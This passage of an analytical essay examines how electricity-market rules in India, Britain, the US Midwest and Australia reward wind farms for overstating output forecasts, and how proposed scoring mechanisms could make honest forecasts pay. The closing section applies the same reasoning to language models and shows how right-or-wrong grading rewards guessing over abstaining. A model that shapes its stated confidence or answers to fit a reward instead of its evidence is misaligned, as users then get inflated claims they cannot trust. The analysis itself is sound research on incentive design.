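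If the accusation is true, the new denominator cannot be the cause, because the formula still divided by capacity at the time. A bad forecast would produce the same pattern, and so would doubt about whether the companies would ever have to pay the penalties. A farm that sells its schedule earns the contract price on every MWh it overstates, and only the charge for the shortfall makes this unprofitable. The companies were contesting their charges in court, and a year earlier the court had ordered the dispatch centre to take no coercive action against them. Overscheduling could therefore have been profitable, but the judgment contains no evidence that this was the companies' motive.

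That case concerns the previous rules, from 2022. Three industry associations have separately challenged the 2024 regulations in the same court, which has also barred coercive action against them while it considers their challenge. CERC made enforcement of its March 2026 order depend on the outcome, and PSUWatch's *CERC tightens DSM for wind and solar generators* reports that opponents have challenged that order as well. India therefore has a detailed timetable for stricter penalties, but farms may not have to pay them.

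### Treating wind farms like coal plants

CERC's May 2026 draft, *(Deviation Settlement Mechanism and Related Matters) (Third Amendment) Regulations, 2026*, would go further by charging new wind and solar farms the same as coal and gas plants. This would apply to farms that bid for contracts from January 2027 and to others that start operating from January 2029. *India's MNRE pushes for separate DSM rules for PV and wind projects* (Ojha, 2026) reports that the renewable energy ministry objected, saying weather-dependent plants should keep separate rules.

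The change would partly restore the incentive to bet on the state of the grid. Charges for conventional plants vary with the grid's frequency, which falls below 50 hertz when power is short and rises above it when there is too much. At 49.90 hertz, a plant receives 115 per cent of its reference price for a surplus and pays 150 per cent for a shortfall. At 50.05 hertz, it receives 50 per cent for a surplus and pays 85 per cent for a shortfall. At both frequencies, the plant therefore gains 15 per cent of the reference price on a deviation that helps the grid and loses 50 per cent on one that harms it.

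If those were the only two possibilities, a farm would need to be more than 77 per cent sure of the grid's state before a deliberate deviation would be profitable. Even then, it could profit only from small deviations, because the favourable rates apply only up to 10 per cent of the schedule or 100 MW, whichever is less.

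## Payments for output that was never produced

The payment rules described so far all compare a schedule with a meter reading. When the British system operator tells a wind farm to stop, the meter shows only that the farm stopped. The operator pays the farm for the output it had declared an hour before delivery, even if the wind would have been too weak to produce it.

The grid operator turns down wind farms mostly in Scotland, which generated 47 per cent of Britain's wind power in 2019, according to Intini and Waterson. Most of the customers live in England, and the lines between them can't carry all the power on a windy day. During the study, the overland routes could carry 4.4 gigawatts and the undersea cable another 2. When more power was due to flow south than the lines could carry, the operator turned down Scottish wind farms and paid plants in England to produce more.

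### What an invented megawatt-hour earns

The farms in the study earned the market price plus a subsidy of just under £50 for each MWh they generated. A farm that had to stop kept the money for the electricity it had sold, so it lost only the subsidy. The operator also paid the farm the price it had asked for stopping, which averaged almost £70 per MWh.

A farm therefore gained about £20 on each real MWh it gave up, but the whole £70 on each MWh it declared and could never have produced, because it lost no subsidy on those. The table shows this for a farm that would have produced 30 MWh, with the subsidy rounded to £50.

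| | Declares 30 MWh | Declares 35 MWh |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for stopping | £2,100 | £2,450 |
| Subsidy lost on 30 MWh | £1,500 | £1,500 |
| Gain from stopping | £600 | £950 |

Overstating output by 17 per cent raises the gain by 58 per cent.

If the operator lets the farm run, the meter reading shows that its declaration was false, but the price charged for wrong declarations was zero. Even a positive price would not have penalized a curtailed farm, because the calculation first adjusts the declaration for the operator's instruction. If a farm declares 35 MWh and obeys an order to produce nothing, its declaration is adjusted to zero, which matches its output, so no error is recorded.

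### How far a side payment moves the report

Suppose the price had not been zero and the farm paid a penalty of *k* times its squared error. Suppose it also gained *g* for each MWh it added to its report. If *m* is the average output it expects and *r* is its report, its expected gain is

*gr* − *k*(*r* − *m*)² − *k* × (variance of output).

The farm can't change the last term. Raising the report slightly gains *g* per MWh and adds 2*k*(*r* − *m*) per MWh to the expected penalty. The farm does best where the two are equal, which is at

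*r* = *m* + *g*/(2*k*).

The report is too high by *g*/(2*k*), however good the forecast. Even a tiny side payment causes some exaggeration, because a slight exaggeration adds almost nothing to a squared penalty. The same formula applies to a language model under the Brier score, where *k* is 1. If the model also earned 0.2 for raising its stated probability from zero to 100 per cent, and proportionally less for smaller increases, it would do best to overstate by 10 percentage points.

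If a wind farm estimates a 30 per cent chance of being curtailed and paid £70 per MWh, *g* is £21. With *k* at £3, the farm would gain most by overstating its forecast by 3.5 MWh. The operator can't easily correct for this, because *g* depends on the farm's private estimate of the chance of curtailment.

This calculation assumes that the farm always pays the penalty. If it pays only when it runs, the penalty applies 70 per cent of the time, and the best overstatement rises to 5 MWh. When curtailment is 90 per cent likely, *g* is £63 and the farm pays the penalty only 10 per cent of the time. The formula gives an overstatement of 105 MWh, more than twice what a 100 MW farm can produce in half an hour. A fixed penalty is therefore weakest on the windy days when a false declaration is most likely to be profitable.

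As *k* falls towards zero, the most profitable overstatement grows without limit. In Britain, where *k* was zero, only three things limited overstatement: a farm couldn't credibly declare more than its capacity, a large enough exaggeration might attract attention, and the rules required a best estimate.

### How much of the Scottish excess was strategy

Together, the 107 Scottish farms overstated their output by an average of 7,518 MWh a day, about 15 per cent of the 51,147 MWh they declared. They did not go as far as declaring full capacity whenever curtailment was possible, as a farm would have done if it cared only about money and feared neither detection nor the law. But their errors were very one-sided. Over the 509 days, the largest daily overstatement was 18,657 MWh and the largest understatement was 520 MWh.

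Intini and Waterson tested for strategic behavior with a regression, in which moving from no chance of curtailment to certain curtailment increased the excess by 2,142 MWh a day (standard error 592). The increase was 3,378 MWh a day (standard error 570) when they used the estimated probability of curtailment as an instrument, a source of variation that the farms could not control.

These effects are statistically clear but don't account for most of the excess. The operator curtailed Scottish farms on 55 per cent of the days. At that average probability, the prospect of curtailment accounts for about 1,170 MWh a day under one estimate and 1,850 MWh under the other, or between a sixth and a quarter of the excess.

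Even the strategic share is uncertain, because the regression doesn't control for how windy each day was. The cable failures were supposed to solve this, but the regression includes the cable's state as a separate variable, so its estimate of the effect of probability comes largely from differences in wind and demand.

The cable outages alone provide little evidence of strategy. The average excess was 7,476 MWh a day when the cable was out and 7,559 MWh when it was working. The paper's text reports a much bigger gap (13,937 against 11,220 MWh), but those figures count curtailed output as overstatement. The excess was a slightly larger share of declared output during the outages, but the weather was calmer then, and a roughly constant excess is a larger share of a smaller output. The calmer weather could also be hiding a small strategic effect, if the excess would have fallen with the wind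 in the absence of strategy.

The percentage excess was smaller on days with curtailment (11%) than on days without it (26%), which is also evidence against strategic exaggeration. The difference may partly be because a farm that already expects nearly full output has little room to exaggerate.

The way the study adds back curtailed output may also explain some of the difference. Suppose a farm would have produced 24 MWh, but declares 30 and has to stop. If the operator measures curtailment from the declaration, as is done for the payment, it records 30 MWh curtailed. The study then adds that to a meter reading of zero and gets 30, so the declaration looks accurate. On days with curtailment, the curtailed volume averaged about 9,200 MWh. Leaving it out of the declared total raises the excess from 11 to about 13 per cent, which is still only half the figure for the other days.

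Much of the excess therefore looks like unpunished carelessness, but carelessness alone should produce errors in both directions. The errors are probably one-sided because firms have a reason to fix a model that forecasts too low, which loses them curtailment income, and to leave alone one that forecasts too high. A firm could then profit from a biased model without adjusting its declarations from day to day, and the regression would detect almost none of this.

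Comparing farms would help to separate the explanations. Thirty of the 107 farms were never curtailed during the study. If these farms overstated as much as the others, curtailment payments would be a poor explanation. Intini and Waterson couldn't make this comparison because they had only combined totals for declared output.

### What the proposed remedies would do

Intini and Waterson propose limiting the payment for stopping to slightly more than the lost subsidy. If the farms had behaved the same way, a payment of £50 per MWh would have reduced what the operator paid them over the study period by £51.1 million, or about 28 per cent. This limit would remove nearly all the profit from giving up a real MWh. But a farm would still earn £50 for each MWh it would never have produced, so the incentive to overstate forecasts would fall by less than a third.

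They also propose raising the price of a wrong declaration above zero. Elexon already calculates the volume, so only the price would have to change. The charge could apply to every error, to errors outside a set margin, or to farms that declare too much over a long period. They don't estimate the effect, because farms would probably change their behaviour.

The theory gives some idea of how high the price would have to be. The existing formula uses absolute error, so the best declaration is a quantile. Take a farm that faces a 30 per cent chance of curtailment at £70 per MWh and pays a charge of *v* per MWh of error when it runs. One more MWh on the declaration gains 0.3 × 70 = £21 on average. It also changes the expected charge by 0.7 × *v* × (2P − 1), where P is the probability that output falls below the declaration. Setting the two equal gives

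P = 1/2 + 15/*v*.

At any price up to £30, the farm would do best to declare full capacity. At £50, about the average price of electricity in the study, the best declaration would be the 80 per cent quantile of its forecast. If the farm expected 30 MWh with a standard deviation of 5 MWh, it would declare 34.2 MWh. A price of £300 would lower the best declaration to the 55 per cent quantile. But an honest farm with the same forecast would then pay about £1,200 for its ordinary errors in each half hour that it ran, while its electricity would sell for only about £1,500.

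### Bloomberg's 121 farms

Acting on a tip, Bloomberg journalists analysed 30 million market records from 2018 to June 2023. They compared each farm's declarations with its output when it was not curtailed, so they did not have to estimate what a stopped farm would have produced. According to Bloomberg's report, republished by Energy Voice, 40 of the 121 farms overstated their output by 10 per cent or more on average, and 27 of those by at least 20 per cent.

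Bloomberg's £51 million estimate of the cost assumes that those 40 farms overstated at a similar rate when they had to stop. The Scottish data cast doubt on this assumption, because the rate of overstatement on days with curtailment was at most half the rate on other days. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out the farms that overstated by less than 10 per cent.

Bloomberg's *Why Wind Farms Are Getting Paid Millions to Turn Off* (2024) summarises the companies' replies, which were similar. The companies said they tried to forecast as accurately as possible, hired outside contractors to help and took the rules seriously. They added that the wind is sometimes very hard to predict, and that neither Ofgem nor the government had ever contacted them about their forecasts.

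Unpredictable wind can explain large errors but not errors that are mostly in one direction. Some farms in the analysis were remarkably accurate, and some understated their output. Traders at accurate firms told the reporters that their wind farms were only a few miles from others whose forecasts were consistently wrong, and that they could see no reason except money. These traders work for competitors, and a neighbouring farm may have different turbines or a worse contractor. Still, the differences between farms make it hard to blame the weather. They also show that most firms did not take full advantage of a rule that let them exaggerate for free.

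### What the authorities did

Bloomberg published its findings on 1 February 2024. The same day, an energy minister condemned the overstatement and Ofgem opened an investigation. Ofgem told City A.M. that enforcement would follow if it found "egregious action or market abuse". It does not appear to have published an outcome.

Two large settlements soon afterwards concerned the prices wind farms asked for stopping generation, not their forecasts, though they are easy to mistake for the result. Dorenell, a Scottish wind farm owned by the French company EDF, agreed to pay £5.53 million, and Beatrice, an offshore wind farm part-owned by SSE, agreed to pay £33.14 million.

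The two farms had government contracts that required them to pay money back when they generated, so they avoided those payments by stopping. Ofgem found that neither Dorenell's nor Beatrice's prices properly reflected this saving. Both farms accepted that they had broken a licence condition that forbids generators from profiting excessively when the network is congested, but said the breach was unintentional.

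Bloomberg's data suggest that the two farms had also overstated their output. Energy Voice puts the overstatement at around 26 per cent for Dorenell from 2018 to June 2023, though less towards the end of that period. For Beatrice, Bloomberg's *UK Wind Farm to Pay £33 Million for Breaching Market Rules* (2024) puts it at 6 to 10 per cent between September 2021 and July 2022. Ofgem's announcements don't mention either figure.

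In 2025 Ofgem opened another case, against the Moray East offshore wind farm. This case also concerns prices, which Ofgem said "appear expensive" compared with the farm's expected cost of reducing output (offshoreWIND.biz, 2025). Ofgem's *Investigation into Moray Offshore Windfarm (East) Limited's compliance with the TCLC* still listed the case as open in December 2025.

A regulator can probably prosecute a firm more easily over its prices than over its forecasts, because it can compare a price with the farm's costs, but to prove that a forecast was dishonest it has to show what the firm believed. The law also limits the penalty. Ofgem's *Compliance of Dorenell Windfarm Limited with the TCLC* explains that £5.53 million was 10 per cent of the farm's expected turnover for 2023, which was probably the most that Ofgem could have imposed after a full investigation. A farm that put the chance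 of such a penalty at one in twenty would expect to lose half a per cent of a year's turnover.

The system operator, NESO, chose to monitor the forecasts directly and published its first guidance in August 2024. Under this guidance, a wind farm's net error over each month should stay within 3 per cent of its available capacity in either direction, and its absolute error below 9.4 per cent. NESO based these limits on what the best tenth of onshore wind units had achieved in their worst month of 2023.

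NESO publishes each unit's errors and offers workshops to firms that miss the limits. After three months it may send a warning, and after six it may report the firm to Ofgem. The guidance sets no charge for inaccuracy, so under it firms pay no penalty until Ofgem acts.

Forecasts improved anyway, and more than half of the fall in wind units' mean net error between 2023 and 2025 came in 2024. That was before formal monitoring began, but it was the year of Bloomberg's report and NESO's first guidance. The wind had presumably not become easier to predict. Some firms may have bought better weather models, but a bias that shrinks by half in two years was probably not very hard to correct. That counts against the companies' explanation, though it doesn't settle whether they had been strategic or careless, because fear of exposure would change either behaviour.

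A firm could still profit by overstating its output within NESO's limits. A farm that produces 30 per cent of its capacity on average can overstate its output by 10 per cent and have a net error of only 3 per cent of capacity. NESO says it may also act on persistent deterioration within the limits, which makes overstating riskier.

Since its September 2026 guidance, NESO has excluded periods with curtailment instructions, which makes the limits harder to meet. When NESO recalculated the 2023 data without those periods, the same method of setting limits gave 3.7 and 10.5 per cent instead of 3 and 9.4, but NESO kept the stricter figures. The exclusion also means a farm that is good at predicting curtailment could exaggerate mainly in periods that NESO won't count. If it guessed wrong and had to run, it could understate its output at other times to bring its monthly net error back towards zero.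 It would exceed the limit on absolute error only if it did this often or by large amounts. There is no evidence that any farm has tried this.

From January 2027, NESO will also monitor other kinds of generators. Plants that can control their output will face tighter limits of 1 per cent for net error and 2.6 per cent for absolute error.

### Over-forecasting in the American Midwest

Wind farms in the American Midwest had their own reasons to overstate their forecast output. The grid there is run by MISO, whose independent market monitor is David Patton of the consultancy Potomac Economics. Patton (2016), in *IMM Quarterly Report*, concluded that "a number of wind suppliers are deliberately over-forecasting."

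MISO uses a farm's forecast as the upper limit when it tells the farm how much to produce. Wind power is cheap, so the instruction usually equals the forecast. In 2015 and 2016, wind farms fell short of these instructions by 146 MW on average, excluding the effects of curtailment. Total wind output was about 5,100 MW in autumn 2016, so the bias was proportionally much smaller than in Scotland. MISO still left transmission lines partly unused because it had reserved space for power the farms never produced.

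Patton identifies several incentives to forecast high. The farms earned a federal tax credit for each MWh they produced, and a high forecast ensured that MISO's instruction would not limit their output. If a farm forecast too little and produced more than its instruction, MISO could charge it for the extra output. The rules priced that output at the lower of the market price and the farm's asking price, which was generally negative because wind farms wanted to run for the tax credit. A farm that forecast too much and fell short lost no revenue, since it couldn't have produced the missing power anyway.

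MISO also guaranteed the profit on electricity that a farm had sold the day before. The guarantee was meant for plants that lost money by following MISO's instructions. But if a farm had sold more electricity than the wind could produce, it could keep its profit by forecasting the amount it had sold. From January 2015 to October 2016, wind farms received $7.5 million under the guarantee. Patton attributes $5.0 million of this to over-forecasting and $2.5 million to curtailment.

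As evidence that the incentives mattered, he notes that the bias was largest as a percentage of output in summer, when electricity prices were high. But summer is also the calm season, and in Scotland the bias was a larger percentage of output in calm weather whatever the incentive. He also found larger errors in 2016 than in 2015. Farms could count on the tax credit more in 2016, because Congress had let it expire at the end of 2014 and restored it retroactively only in December 2015. But higher wind output in 2016 could also have made the errors larger.

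The differences between firms are more persuasive. Most firms overstated their output to some extent, but some, both large and small, had large and lasting biases. The region's farms also sold too little the day before, at about 4,300 MW in autumn 2016 against actual output of 5,100 MW. A weather model that ran high would not explain why the same group sold too little a day ahead and then forecast too much on the day. However, the day-ahead figure is a commercial position, so it may not have been anyone's forecast.

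Patton recommended that MISO check forecasts automatically and correct its instructions when a forecast was wrong. He also wanted it to relax the penalty for extra output when the lines had room, so that wind farms would no longer need a high forecast to run freely. The profit guarantee would end for wind farms once MISO began settling payments every five minutes, because almost all of the money would then be paid for forecast errors.

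## Energy market designs that reward honest forecasts

Researchers have proposed several payment rules that would make an honest forecast a generator's most profitable report. None appears to have been used in a real electricity market, so the case for them rests on proofs and simulations. Australia's grid operator has instead tried comparing each generator's forecast with the operator's own, without changing payments.

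### Paying each farm for what it saves

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) payment gives each participant the amount by which its presence lowers everyone else's costs. Suppose a grid needs 50 MWh. Gas power costs £50 per MWh if the operator orders it the day before and £150 at the last minute. Farm A is certain to produce 20 MWh. Farm B has an 80 per cent chance of producing 20 MWh and otherwise produces nothing. Neither farm has running costs.

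The operator's cheapest plan is to order 10 MWh of gas the day before and buy another 20 MWh at the last minute if B fails. The expected cost is £500 + 0.2 × £3,000 = £1,100. Without B, the operator would order 30 MWh for £1,500, so B earns the difference, £400 on average. Without A, the expected cost would be £2,100, so A earns £1,000. A earns 2.5 times as much as B, though its average output is only a quarter higher, because the operator has to buy expensive last-minute gas when B fails.

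The day before, the operator pays B £1,000 for the 20 MWh of gas that the operator no longer has to order. If B then produces nothing, it must pay the £3,000 bill for last-minute gas. Suppose B's true chance of producing is only 50 per cent.

| B's reported chance | Gas ordered the day before | Payment to B the day before | B's expected last-minute bill | B's expected income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
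| 50% (honest) | 30 MWh | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| 80% | 10 MWh | £1,000 | £1,500 | −£500 |

*Truthful Production Uncertainty in Electricity Markets* (Singhal, Mitridati and Romao, 2026) designs a market around this payment. The day before delivery, each producer reports a whole forecast distribution, and the operator uses the reports to choose plants and reserves. On the delivery day, each producer reports what it can actually produce and what it would cost to adjust that amount. Each stage has its own payment, as in the example.

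Honesty is optimal for a producer because its income, apart from terms it can't influence, equals the system's total cost with the sign reversed. The producer therefore wants that cost to be as low as possible, and so does the operator, which chooses the cheapest plan according to the reports. A false report can't lead the operator to a cheaper plan than an honest one would.

This argument holds on the day of delivery whatever the other producers report, but the day before, it holds only if they are honest. If B has a 50 per cent chance of producing and claims 80 per cent, the operator orders too little gas. A can correct this by claiming it will produce nothing, which makes the operator order 30 MWh instead of 10. The expected cost falls from £2,000 to £1,500, and A collects the £500 saving.

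B gains too, because the operator now believes that without B it would have had to order 50 MWh. Together, the two farms expect to earn £2,500 by lying, compared with £1,000 if both are honest, for the same electricity. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that their mechanism is open to collusion but don't measure how much it could cost.

The guarantee is also weaker than strict propriety. If B's true chance is 80 per cent, it earns the same £400 whether it reports 70, 80 or 100, because the operator orders 10 MWh of gas in each case. A side payment could then determine which figure B reports, as with India's penalty-free band.

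B must also accept a large risk, because it makes £1,000 four times out of five but loses £2,000 one time in five. Singhal and colleagues prove only that an honest producer will not lose money on average.

They also do not prove that consumers' payments would cover the cost. In the example with B at 80 per cent, the farms receive £1,400 and gas costs £1,100. The grid would have paid the same £2,500 total for 50 MWh of gas, so consumers save nothing from having wind power.

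The researchers simulated five producers, each averaging 20 MWh, on a grid that needed 100 MWh. A producer's average income was highest when it reported its true uncertainty. One producer's output had a standard deviation of 32 MWh, so the operator left it out and bought 19 MWh of controllable power instead. The average cost was €416. In a market where producers reported only their average output, the cost was €471 if the operator assumed a standard deviation of 2 MWh for everyone and €1,162 if it assumed 10 MWh.

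The last figure is hard to accept. The two comparison markets had the same five producers and no controllable power, and the only difference was that one held 27 MWh more in reserve. That extra reserve cost €270 and, in the model as described, could not have raised any other cost. The saving of about 12 per cent against the €471 market is a safer estimate of the benefit.

The simulation is a weak test of market power because the operator could buy unlimited controllable power at €6 per MWh, which made any producer easy to replace. VCG removes a large firm's reason to hold back output, but only by paying the firm everything its absence would cost, including the cost of blackouts if the grid can't do without it.

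### Scoring an effect on the grid's forecast

Koumpis and colleagues design a penalty for a day-ahead market operator with less information. The operator sees every buyer's reported demand and, later, the country's total consumption, but not how much each buyer used, so it can't score individual reports against meter readings.

They focus on prosumers, who both use and produce electricity. Households rarely trade in wholesale markets themselves, so the participant is usually a company that pools many of them. Suppose the company owns a plant that costs £60 per MWh to run and is the last one needed to balance the grid. The price is then £60 per MWh, so the plant makes no profit. If the company reports too little demand the day before, the shortage may force the operator to call on a £100 plant as well. Every plant then receives £100 per MWh, and the company's plant makes a profit of £40 per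 MWh. The lie is profitable if the plant's profit exceeds what the company pays for the electricity it failed to order.

In the model, a buyer that owns no plants gains less from lying as the market grows, because it has less influence on prices. A prosumer's gain doesn't shrink, since it depends on the costs of the plants that balance the grid.

To calculate the penalty, the operator makes two forecasts of the grid's imbalance from past data, one using every participant's reports and the other leaving out one participant's. The operator then uses a strictly proper scoring rule to score each forecast against the ideal of no imbalance. If including the participant makes the score worse, the participant pays the difference, less a rebate based on what an average honest participant would pay.

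The penalty makes participants "approximately" honest, in the sense that lying can raise their expected income only slightly. It doesn't follow that their reports are close to the truth. The limit on the gain is a small amount that vanishes in large markets, plus

*w*² / (2μ),

where *w* measures how much the prosumer earns by shifting the imbalance and μ is the strength of the penalty. As with the wind farm's side payment under a squared penalty, doubling μ halves the possible gain but never removes it.

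A stronger penalty also costs honest participants more if their demand is unusual. In a simulated market, a penalty strength of 150 removed all profit from lying and cost an honest prosumer at most $25 an hour, or 0.5 per cent of its income.

The method has a serious gap because the operator has to assume that all participants use equal shares of the electricity. Suppose three participants use 10, 10 and 40 MWh, and the largest reports only 30. The reports add up to 50 MWh, so the grid is 10 MWh short. When the operator leaves out the largest participant, it assumes that the other two use two thirds of the total, or 40 MWh, although they reported 20. The forecast is then off by 20 MWh without the largest participant and only 10 MWh with it, so that participant pays no penalty for lying.

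The proof doesn't account for this because it assumes the penalty always applies in full, whereas the rule sets it to zero for anyone who seems to improve the forecast. The guarantee is therefore weakest for large participants, which have the most market power. Collusion creates a similar problem. If several prosumers understate their demand together, removing any one of them still leaves a poor forecast, so none appears responsible.

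The theorem also assumes that a lie always leaves the grid further from balance than the truth would. If other participants have reported too much, a participant that reports too little may bring the total closer to balance and improve its score.

The budget is less of a problem because the penalties go into a separate account, and European rules require the operator to return any surplus to grid users.

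Koumpis and colleagues tested the penalty on Greek data, treating low-, medium- and high-voltage customers as three participants. They kept only the days on which reported demand was no higher than actual consumption, and inferred each group's "true" demand by assuming that its reports had maximised its income. With the penalty, the average simulated imbalance fell from 614 to 24 MWh. This suggests that participants who lie for profit would respond to the penalty. The test assumed that Greek buyers lie, so it isn't evidence that they do.

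Day-ahead electricity purchases in three European countries were persistently below consumption, which is separate evidence of lying. However, buyers can also get electricity through long-term contracts or later trading, which may explain some of the gap.

### Cooperatives of small generators

In *Cooperatives of Distributed Energy Resources for Efficient Virtual Power Plants*, Chalkiadakis, Robu and colleagues considered but rejected paying group members for their marginal contributions. Like farm A above, a member could profit by guessing and correcting the others' mistakes instead of reporting its own forecast.

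Their groups consist of wind turbines and other generators that are too small to deal with the grid operator alone. The members sell their electricity together and submit one forecast, in which their errors partly cancel. The operator pays the group

price × output × log(output) × accuracy factor.

The accuracy factor is 1 for a perfect forecast and falls nearly to zero when the error is as large as the output. The logarithm gives larger groups a higher price. The group then divides the money according to each member's output and accuracy. If all forecasts are accurate, no subset of members can earn more by leaving.

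The rule doesn't reward an honest average, though. The farm in the Indian example is equally likely to produce 20 or 60 MWh. If it forecasts its average of 40 MWh, it gets a reduced price when it produces 60 and almost nothing when it produces 20. Forecasting 60 is more profitable, because the farm then gets the full price for 60 MWh half the time.

*Rewarding Cooperative Virtual Power Plant Formation Using Scoring Rules* (Robu, Chalkiadakis and colleagues, 2016) describes a scheme in which a farm reports a distribution of possible errors instead of a single figure. The report is scored with the continuous ranked probability score, which applies the Brier score to the chance that the error will be below each possible level and adds up the results. This score is strictly proper, but the scheme then converts it to a number between 0 and 1 and multiplies it by the farm's output and a base price.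 After these two steps, an honest report no longer guarantees the farm its highest expected payment.

Suppose the farm that produces either 20 or 60 MWh forecasts an average of 40 MWh, and the base price is £50 per MWh. If it honestly reports that the two outputs are equally likely, it receives 80 per cent of the base price either way, or £1,600 on average. If it claims a 90 per cent chance of the higher output, it receives 99 per cent of the base price when it produces 60 MWh and 55 per cent when it produces 20, for an average of £1,761. The farm earns more by lying because the false forecast raises the price when it has more output to sell and lowers it when it has less.

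The conversion would distort reports even without the multiplication. If the farm believed the higher output had an 80 per cent chance, it would do best to report about 93 per cent. The published proofs do not account for either problem because they assume that an honest report scores best for every outcome, whereas a proper scoring rule guarantees this only on average. The operator could restore that guarantee by paying the full price for output and adding the original score multiplied by a fixed sum. It could also limit how far a farm could exaggerate by checking the farm's reported distribution against its past forecast errors.

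The rule for dividing the money also leaves some of it undistributed. When calculating a member's share, the formula treats that member as perfectly accurate in the denominator, so that its report affects only the numerator. As a result, the shares add up to less than the whole. With two equal members that each score 0.8, 11 per cent is left over, and with sixteen it is about 1.5 per cent. Robu and colleagues suggest using the remainder for running costs. *A Coalitional Stable and Fair Reward Allocation for Dynamic Virtual Power Plants* (2026) instead requires a group to pay out exactly what it earns, alongside truthfulness and stability.

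Both research teams simulated whether generators would gain by joining a group, but none of the simulated generators tried to lie. Chalkiadakis and colleagues used a year of wind data from a Spanish wind farm and treated its 24 turbines as separate firms. As forecasts went from very accurate to very poor, a turbine's daily income fell from about €1,700 to €800 on its own, but only from €2,700 to €2,600 in a group.

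Much of this benefit comes from the design of the simulation. Even with nearly perfect forecasts, a turbine earned about €1,000 more in a group, because the rule pays larger groups more. Consumers would have to fund that bonus, and it would encourage generators to combine into groups with more market power. The simulation also drew each turbine's errors independently, so the errors cancelled out more than they would among real turbines in the same wind.

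Robu and colleagues calculated the output of 16 British wind farms from ten weeks of forecast and actual wind speeds, not from meter readings. Every farm, including the best forecasters, earned more per unit in the group than alone.

### Changing the imbalance price

Just and Weber complained that firms in Germany could profit from deviations without paying for the reserves those deviations required. Haring, Kirschen and Andersson (2015), in *Incentive Compatible Imbalance Settlement*, find a similar fault in European markets generally. They object that most penalties followed rules of thumb and didn't make the cost of reserve capacity clear. They propose dividing the costs of reserves and energy among participants so that participants choose to be truthful.

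Charging for reserves would remove one source of profit from false schedules and help the operator cover its costs. But a guarantee of truthfulness covers only the income that the settlement controls, which excludes curtailment payments.

*Optimal Electricity Imbalance Pricing* addresses market power, which the other designs mostly don't cover. Suppose each MWh that a large firm holds back from the day-ahead market raises the price there by 1p. If the firm sells 1,000 MWh in that market, holding back one more MWh earns it about £10. The proposed rule lowers the firm's imbalance price by 1p for every MWh it sells day-ahead, so the MWh it held back sells for £10 less, which cancels the gain. In the model, the firm does best to sell its expected output day-ahead, which makes the amount it sells an honest forecast of its average output.

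In a simulation with two large firms supplying 90 per cent of the electricity, the rule cut the waste from inefficient production by almost 80 per cent compared with single pricing. To apply it, the operator would need to know how strongly each firm's sales affect the price. The rule is also "untested in practice", according to the paper. For a small wind farm the discount is close to zero, so the farm could still profit from a bet on the imbalance price.

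### Comparing forecasts with an independent one

The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) instructs generators every five minutes, so it needs a forecast of how much each wind and solar farm could produce in the next five. It originally used only its own forecasting systems. In *Semi-Scheduled Generation Dispatch Self-Forecast* (2018), AEMO announced that from January 2019 it might use a farm's own forecast instead, if the forecast passed an initial assessment and continued to perform well.

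AEMO's draft procedure, *Semi-Scheduled Generation Self-Forecast* (2018), compares a farm's forecasts with AEMO's own by average absolute error and by root mean squared error, which gives more weight to large misses. If the farm's forecasts are worse on average, AEMO stops using them, according to *Delving deeper into dispatch availability self-forecasting performance*, an article on the Australian electricity website WattClarity.

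This approach doesn't require anyone to calculate the right penalty, so budget balance isn't a problem. Firms also can't defeat it by coordinating their reports, as long as the operator's forecast doesn't depend on what they submit.

A farm that forecasts better than AEMO can add some bias to its forecasts and still pass the assessment, which measures only accuracy. Suppose AEMO's forecasts are 6 MW too high or 6 MW too low, equally often, and the farm's are 4 MW too high or too low, also equally often. If the farm adds 4 MW to every forecast, its errors become 8 MW and zero. Its average absolute error is still 4 MW, and its root mean squared error rises to 5.7 MW, still below AEMO's 6 MW. The farm passes on both measures while overstating its output by 4 MW on average. A limit on net error, like the one NESO uses in Britain, could detect this bias.

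The draft also lets a farm withdraw an approved forecast for any five-minute period, and AEMO's own forecast can then replace it. A farm that knew both forecasts could use whichever was higher. The forecasts used would then be too high on average, even if neither source was biased.

Some Australian farms seem to have biased their forecasts. WattClarity's *AER sends clear message on self-forecasting behaviours* reports that the country's energy regulator has "significant concerns" about farms doing this for commercial benefit, and thinks they shouldn't treat forecasts as commercial parameters. This is a good reason to think the assessment didn't prevent bias, but it doesn't show how many farms biased their forecasts or by how much.

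In November 2022, AEMO replaced its benchmark, an outside supplier's forecasting system, with a system of its own. It stopped rejecting farms' forecasts for about three months so that farms could adapt. A more accurate benchmark leaves farms less room to bias their forecasts, because they can lose less accuracy before they do worse than the benchmark. In April 2023, AEMO also changed how it assesses the forecasts, and its *Semi-Scheduled Generation Dispatch Self-Forecast* (2023) sets out a version from that August.

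On 8 June 2025, according to WattClarity, Australia also changed how it divides the cost of the reserves that continuously correct the grid's frequency. If farms had been biasing their forecasts to reduce their share, the bias should have changed then too. A researcher could check this by comparing the farms' forecasts with AEMO's before and after that date, much as Fabra and Imelda used changes in Spanish subsidies.

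## Language models trained and tested under scoring rules

Training software makes a language model more likely to produce forecasts like its better-scoring ones. The model gets no payment and usually no description of the scoring rule, whereas a wind firm can read its payment rule and work out which schedule earns the most.

Each adjustment to the model compares a handful of its forecasts with a single outcome. If an event with a 10 per cent chance happens, the highest forecast in the group scores best, and only the average over many events moves forecasts back towards 10 per cent. If every forecast in the group is 30 per cent, all the scores are equal and the model learns nothing, even if the evidence supports a very different figure.

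A strictly proper rule determines which report is best for a firm. When the rule is used to train a model, it determines only what the model would report if training reached the optimum, and only on the kinds of question that training covered. After a few hundred steps, the model may still be some way from that optimum, and it may behave differently on other questions.

### Why right-or-wrong rewards encourage guessing

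Many tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while abstaining scores none. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove that abstaining is never the best response under such a rule, provided at least one answer has some chance of being right.

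OpenAI's article *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24 per cent correctly and 75 per cent wrongly, and abstained on 1 per cent. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22 per cent correctly and 26 per cent wrongly, and abstained on 52 per cent. The older model is slightly ahead on accuracy, but if each correct answer added a point and each wrong answer subtracted one, it would score −51 per 100 questions and the newer model −4.

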